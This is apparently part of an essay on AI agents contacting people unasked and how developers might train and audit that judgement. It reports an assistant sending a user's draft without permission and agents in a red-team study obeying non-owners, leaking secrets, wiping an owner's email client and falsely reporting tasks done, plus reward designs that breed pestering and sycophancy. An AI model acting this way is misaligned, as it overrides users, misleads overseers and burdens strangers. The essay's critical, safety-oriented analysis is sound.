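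Bhatia (2026), a journalist who signed up in September, describes a similar experience in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*. He was drafting a reply to a company's PR representative with Instinct's help, and Instinct sent it while he was still deciding what to say. Nothing bad came of it, but he has since told Instinct to always ask for permission.

The PR representative had presumably written in the hope of a reply, so there was little doubt that they were willing to receive one. But Bhatia hadn't given the assistant permission to send it. The assistant treated his work on a draft as approval, although people often write drafts to find out whether they want to send anything.

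Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) tells users that completing tasks for them may include "engaging third parties". That is at most a general warning that the assistant may contact people. It can't show that a user approved a particular message, just as hiring a secretary doesn't mean approving every letter they write.

The incident database lists Stanton's case as an incident, whereas an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* classes the reports about Instinct as a hazard because nobody had documented any harm. The database's approach is better, because even a harmless email goes out in the user's name and the user can't take it back.

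This mistake is easier to prevent than the others, because an assistant can ask its own user without bothering a stranger. If it asks about every message, though, the user may start approving drafts without reading them. For routine replies, it could instead show the user the final text and send it after ten minutes unless they cancel. The user's silence would count as approval only if they had agreed to this arrangement beforehand and were looking at the screen when the ten minutes began.

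## How can this judgement be trained and audited?

To train an agent to judge whether contact is welcome, developers can ask the people it contacts whether they were glad of it, and find out whether some of the people it left alone would have been. Most systems already record replies, complaints or the number of people who stopped. Those figures are easier to collect, but they don't show who was glad of the contact, and they leave out everyone the agent never approached.

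### Four labels for one message

A model learns to predict the label, or answer, attached to each training example. If an agent writes to the retired engineer about the bridge, a developer could label that contact in four ways.

| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer replied | The message arrived and got an answer | Includes polite refusals and replies from people who felt obliged |
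| An observer thought the message fitting | Custom, as the observer understands it | Observers misread strangers too |
| The engineer later said it was welcome | The recipient's own view | Someone has to ask, and many people won't answer |
| The engineer complained | Strong annoyance | Most annoyed people just delete the message |

The recipient's later answer is the best of these, though it mixes their reaction to the first email with their reaction to the correspondence that followed. An engineer who enjoyed the correspondence may forget that the first email was irritating. It helps to ask recipients separately whether they were glad to get this message and whether they would want another like it from a stranger. A link at the foot of the original email can lead to both questions, which avoids sending a second email.

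The observer's label is still worth keeping because, if consent is a communicated act, it comes closer to what matters. The agent made an excusable mistake if the engineer did not want a message that the observer thought fitting. But if the engineer was delighted by a message the observer thought unfitting, the agent was lucky, and training on that success would encourage it to take the same chance with everyone else.

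Research on assistants uses labels of very different quality. Wang and colleagues got the labels for their group-chat benchmark by asking the participants, since a transcript can't show when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent. Liu and colleagues trained their small gate on weaker labels. They counted an event as a good moment to speak if someone had explicitly accepted a suggestion, or if the training data contained a suggested task for the event, which shows only that there was something to suggest.

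### An 80% reply rate that did harm

Suppose an agent has a list of 1,000 people who might know about old bridges. It writes to 200 of them, and 160 reply. The developer then asks those 160 how they felt about being contacted. Of these, 100 say they were glad, and 60 say they would rather the agent had left them alone.

Of the people contacted, 80% replied, but only 50% have said that they welcomed the message. The true share could be as high as 70% if all 40 people who never replied also welcomed it.

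If each welcome contact scores 1 and each unwanted one scores −3, the people who replied give a total of 100 − 180 = −80. Even if all 40 silent people were glad to be contacted, the total would be −40, so the agent did more harm than good. A developer who measured only replies would have expanded the campaign.

These figures also don't measure how many of the other 800 people wanted a message. The share of the whole list that would have welcomed one could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those 800 did, to 94%, if all of them did.

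This is selection bias, because the agent's choices determined whose answers the developer saw. Retraining on those answers can make it worse. If the agent wrongly predicts that people over 70 dislike email, it won't write to them, so it will never get a label that contradicts the prediction. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because the agent writes to people who don't want to hear from it and some of them say so. Over several rounds of training, an agent can therefore get better at avoiding unwanted contact while learning almost nothing about the contact people would have welcomed.

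### Finding out about the other 800

There are three partial remedies. All are standard in statistics, but using them on agents that write to strangers is mostly still a proposal.

**Surveys.** The developer could ask a random 100 of the 800 whether they would have welcomed a question about a bridge. If 30 said yes, the best estimate for all 800 would be 240, give or take 70. But people predict their own reactions badly, as the Chicago commuters did when they imagined talking to a stranger. And the people who answer a stranger's survey are probably those who mind strangers' messages least.

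Surveying people whom the agent left alone is ethically difficult because the survey is itself unsolicited contact. It is better to survey people who have joined a research panel, or visitors who have already stopped at an information desk, even though neither group is typical.

**Small randomised trials.** The agent could instead write to a few randomly chosen people it would normally have left alone, then ask how they felt about it. They would be judging a real message rather than an imagined one. In the café study, the robotic trash barrel similarly approached people whether or not they looked available, but the study recorded whether they used the barrel, not whether they welcomed the approach.

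Such a trial knowingly bothers some people to gain information, and the average loss depends on whom it includes. With the same values as before, contacting someone who is 70% likely to welcome it loses 0.2 on average. Contacting someone who is 30% likely to welcome it loses 1.8, nine times as much. It therefore makes sense to run trials on people just below the 75% threshold, though these trials will reveal little about people far below it.

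The trial should never include people who have refused contact or whom the law protects from the message. If it withholds messages from people the agent would normally contact, it must still send them urgent warnings. Someone who gains nothing from extra contact should approve the plan, because the recipients have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

**Reweighting** uses the answers the developer already has and lets each person contacted stand in for similar people who weren't. Suppose 200 people on the list had published an invitation to write, and the agent contacted 160 of them (80%). The other 800 had published only an address, and the agent contacted 40 of them (5%). Of the 200 people contacted, the 40 who never replied eventually answer the survey too, and eight of them were glad to have been contacted. That brings the total who were glad to 108, with 96 from the first group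 and 12 from the second.

Dividing each number by that group's chance of contact gives an estimate for the whole list:

96 / 0.80 + 12 / 0.05 = 120 + 240 = 360

So about 36% of the list would have welcomed a message, compared with 54% of the people who got one.

The estimate assumes that the agent chose people within each group effectively at random. If it picked those 40 people because their websites mentioned bridges, the remaining 760 were probably less keen and 360 is too high. Each glad person in the second group counts as 20 people, so two more would raise the estimate by 40. If the agent never writes to people whose websites are in Welsh, their chance of contact is zero and weighting can't show what they want.

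More precise weights need more information about each person. A developer could end up profiling 1,000 strangers to check whether the agent was right not to bother 800 of them. Using broad groups, and recording counts instead of names for the people left alone, is less accurate but much easier to justify.

### How a reward for replies leads to persistence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Suppose an agent earns one point for each person who replies, and anyone who has not yet replied has a 20% chance of answering the next message. One message earns an average of 0.2 points per person. Sending up to four reminders more than triples that average, to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. A sixth message would add a little more, and under this reward the agent never has a reason to stop messaging people who haven't replied.

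The agent would even earn a point for a reply that said "please stop writing to me".

Deducting points for complaints helps much less than one might expect, because so few people complain. Blackstone's campaigns in Canada drew roughly one complaint for every 6,400 emails. At that rate, even if only 1% of messages got a reply and each reply earned one point, the deduction per complaint would have to exceed 64 points before sending another message lowered the agent's expected score.

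Something similar has happened with flattery. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, recounts how OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's own rules discouraged. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case shows that a reward for immediate approval can undermine a written rule, though it did not involve contacting anyone. Such ratings also leave out strangers who receive an agent's email, because only users can give them.

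OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the latest revision of the Model Spec, commits the company to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is a good reason not to train a companion app to guilt-trip people who say goodbye. It offers less protection to the people an agent contacts, because an agent that pesters strangers until they answer may greatly benefit its user.

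A better reward would give one point for each contact that the recipient later called welcome, deduct three for each unwanted one and give nothing for just getting a reply. The bridge campaign would then score 108 − (92 × 3) = −168. The rule to stop after a refusal should stay outside the reward, so that no number of points can outweigh it. An obvious weakness of this proposal is that an agent could learn to flatter people into a good rating, so developers would still have to read a sample of the messages.

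### What published specifications require

AI companies also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Unrequested contact is often one of those situations.

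According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's new Spec says it wants models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of those affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms. A stranger's annoyance is a foreseeable consequence of many emails, and the customs about writing to professors or journalists are professional norms. A model that applied these principles could work out a decent rule for when and how to contact people.

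*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model may predict what its user would decide after more thought, but should not treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". This distinction between hypothetical and actual consent matters as much for recipients as for users.

Mowshowitz also reports three changes that affect contact less directly:

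- Models should not get around a restriction by delegating. An agent that may not email someone should not ask another agent to do it.
- Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that assumes its outbox is simulated could be writing to real people.
- The instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override.

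The last change is a little worrying for recipients, because an email's effect on the engineer is a side effect of the user's project, and users can waive only their own objections to it. However, Mowshowitz cites an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Other principles about harm also still apply.

Much of OpenAI's guidance concerns the user's permission. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. An agent following that advice might ask Marta whether she wants to write to Daniel, but she may not know whether Daniel wants to hear from her.

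*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the new Spec's examples, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants and the model should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. The example covers the user's privacy but not whether the colleagues want a message. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, which seems true of this one. Deciding whether to send the message at eleven at night would be harder.

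Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a higher standard for behaviour that nobody requested than for requested behaviour. It also says Claude should care about the wellbeing of people besides those who instruct it. Under the higher standard, a thank-you note like the one to Rob Pike would need an especially good justification, because the organisers had asked for kind acts in general but nobody had asked for that email.

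The two companies' principles give a model reasons to hesitate, but they don't specify what counts as an invitation to write, how many messages a person should get, or what to do about silence. A short clause could address all three by requiring an agent to identify what the recipient did that invites the contact, send one message, and stop unless the recipient shows interest.

Even a good clause would not guarantee good behaviour. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

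### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

Developers could train a model on thousands of examples of good and bad contact, or teach it why contact is sometimes unwelcome and hope that it applies those reasons to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared these two kinds of approach on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

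The study did not test whether models contact people appropriately, so its result may not carry over. There is some reason to expect that it will, because customs about contact vary too much for any set of examples to cover. A model that has only learned to obey a "no unsolicited requests" notice on professors' websites might miss the same refusal in a martial arts directory's terms of use, while a model that understands why such notices matter would be more likely to look for one.

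Training models on the reasons for decisions could also make them better at inventing excuses for contact. Developers could test for this fairly cheaply by training one model on 500 cases with only the right decision, and another on the same cases with reasons included. Both models would then make decisions in settings neither had seen, such as phone calls or a robot in a hospital, and recipients would judge the results.

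Auditors should keep their cases private and write new ones regularly. If developers train on cases that closely resemble the audit, a better score may show only that the model has learned to pass that audit.

### What an audit should measure

An audit of contact needs at least the five parts below. Researchers have tried some of them on related problems, but the complete set is a proposal.

| Measure | How to do it | What exists already |
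|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare predicted chances of a welcome with what recipients said | Tests on assistants' gates, using other labels |
| Both errors, by group | Estimate unwanted and missed contact separately for each group | Comparisons of reply rates by the sender's apparent race and gender |
| Time to stop | Measure from the refusal to the last message or movement | No test among the trials and cases above |
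| Repeated contact | Count messages per recipient across all agents | A control that iLands was reviewing |
| Grounds for contact | Check a record made before each message | Partial records that commercial senders kept |

**Calibration** matters because an agent that overestimates how welcome it is will pass the contact threshold when it shouldn't. Suppose the bridge agent gave 120 of the 200 people an 80% chance of welcoming its email and the other 80 a 90% chance. If 54 people in each group were glad to get it, the actual rates were 45% and 68%. The agent predicted an average of 84%, but only 54% of the 200 people were glad, so it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. It should not have emailed either group, because both rates were below the 75% threshold.

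That check covers only people the agent contacted. An auditor needs the surveys or randomised trials to learn whether the people the agent rated at 40% had a 40% chance of being glad.

**Both errors** need separate figures, because an agent can reduce either one to zero by contacting nobody or everybody. Using the reweighted estimates, the bridge agent's results would be:

| Group | Willing people it missed | Unwilling people it contacted |
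|---|---|---|
| Had invited messages | 24 of 120 (20%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Had published only an address | 228 of 240 (95%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |
| Everyone | 252 of 360 (70%) | 92 of 640 (14%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that the agent bothered most of the unwilling people who had published an invitation, presumably because it ignored what the invitations were for. It also overlooked nearly all the willing people who hadn't published one. The bottom row alone makes the agent look cautious, as if it could safely write more often.

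Auditors should also compare how the agent treats groups it is likely to misread, such as autistic people and people from cultures with different habits of eye contact. The agent shouldn't guess who belongs to these groups, so auditors can recruit volunteers who say which group they belong to. With 20 volunteers in a group, one person changes the result by five percentage points, so small differences between groups mean little. Large differences need an explanation, but they don't always show unfairness, because one threshold can produce different error rates when groups differ in how many people want contact.

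**Time to stop** should be very short for a robot. For email, the auditor should also count messages sent after the refusal, which should be zero. The auditor should report the worst case and the number of failures, because an average would be misleading. If an agent stops within a second in 99 cases and takes a week in the hundredth, the average is about 1.7 hours, which isn't close to any of the actual times. Test refusals should include polite ones like Heifer's, an unsubscribe request, a person walking away, and a refusal that reaches one agent while another has a message queued.

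Auditors who examine agents one by one will miss cases where several agents contact the same person, so the company should count contacts by recipient. It can keep this count centrally and return only "yes" or "no" when an agent checks whether it may write, so that agents don't see each other's correspondence. Counting across companies would be much harder, because they would have to share information about whom their agents contact.

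### A record of the grounds

For each first contact, the agent's software should save a short record before the message goes out:

- who authorised the message, and for what purpose
- where the address came from, with a dated copy of the page
- what the recipient did that suggests they would welcome it
- whether the agent looked for a refusal, and where
- the predicted chance of a welcome
- how many messages the recipient has already had from the company's agents

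Agents should record why they inferred consent before they contact someone, because an explanation written after a complaint is likely to be an excuse. Canadian law already puts the burden of proving consent on commercial senders, but agents should keep these records for other messages too.

An auditor could then take 100 records at random and look for each stated reason on the saved page. "The town's website lists bridge inspections among Daniel's duties" is easy to check this way, but "Daniel would probably find this valuable" is not. A high share of reasons like the second would show that the agent was treating its own predictions as permission.

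These records also hold personal information about people who may never have heard of the company. The company should delete the page copy and other details after a fixed period, but keep any refusal for as long as its agents might write again. Recipients should be able to ask why an agent contacted them and get the saved reason. A reason like "because a list I bought included your name" is embarrassing, so knowing that recipients could read it might discourage some of the worst messages.

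### Agents that answer to the wrong person

An audit also needs people who try to make the agent go wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers talked to six agents, and many tried to break them. The agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat service. An owner set up each agent and controlled its permissions.

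The agents repeatedly failed to distinguish their owners from other people. Some followed unauthorised instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices to other agents. Some were also vulnerable to people who faked an identity, and libellous claims spread between agents.

In one case, a researcher called Natalie gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for that. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. It asked her twice to confirm, and when she agreed both times, it disabled its email client and lost access to its mail.

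Ash checked carefully but asked the wrong person. Natalie could release Ash from a promise made to her, but she had no authority over an account that Chris had provided. An agent that emails strangers because its user approved makes a similar mistake by accepting the user's permission in place of the recipient's. An audit should therefore record who gave each permission as well as whether the agent asked for it.

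Everyday contact more typically involves a less dramatic problem. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. They first had it devise its own way of tracking replies, then eventually restricted it to unread messages. Fixing the instruction took several days. A test of repeated contact would have revealed the problem quickly.

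The agents were free to act unprompted but rarely did. The software woke them every 30 minutes by default, but they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead of starting something themselves. The researchers gave them only the names of laboratory members to greet by email, and some agents needed help finding the right address. The study therefore provides more evidence about agents that respond badly to people than about agents that decide on their own to write to strangers.

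The study by Shapira and colleagues also can't show how common the failures are. They were looking for vulnerabilities, and one clear example is enough to establish a vulnerability. They gave the agents more freedom than most owners should, and the agents' software came with a warning that it was not meant for several people to use at once.

Two of the findings should change how companies run audits. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An auditor therefore needs logs from the mail server, because an agent that wrongly believes it has removed someone from a list will report that it has. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so an agent could have rewritten a rule against contacting strangers, perhaps at a stranger's request.

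Rules about contact are safer in separate software that the agent can't change. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a broadly similar design for dots, its always-on agents, in which users set their own rules and a separate check runs before the agents act. A check like that could look up past refusals and count recent messages before the agent sends an email. An auditor could test it by asking someone else's agent to write to a person who has already said no.
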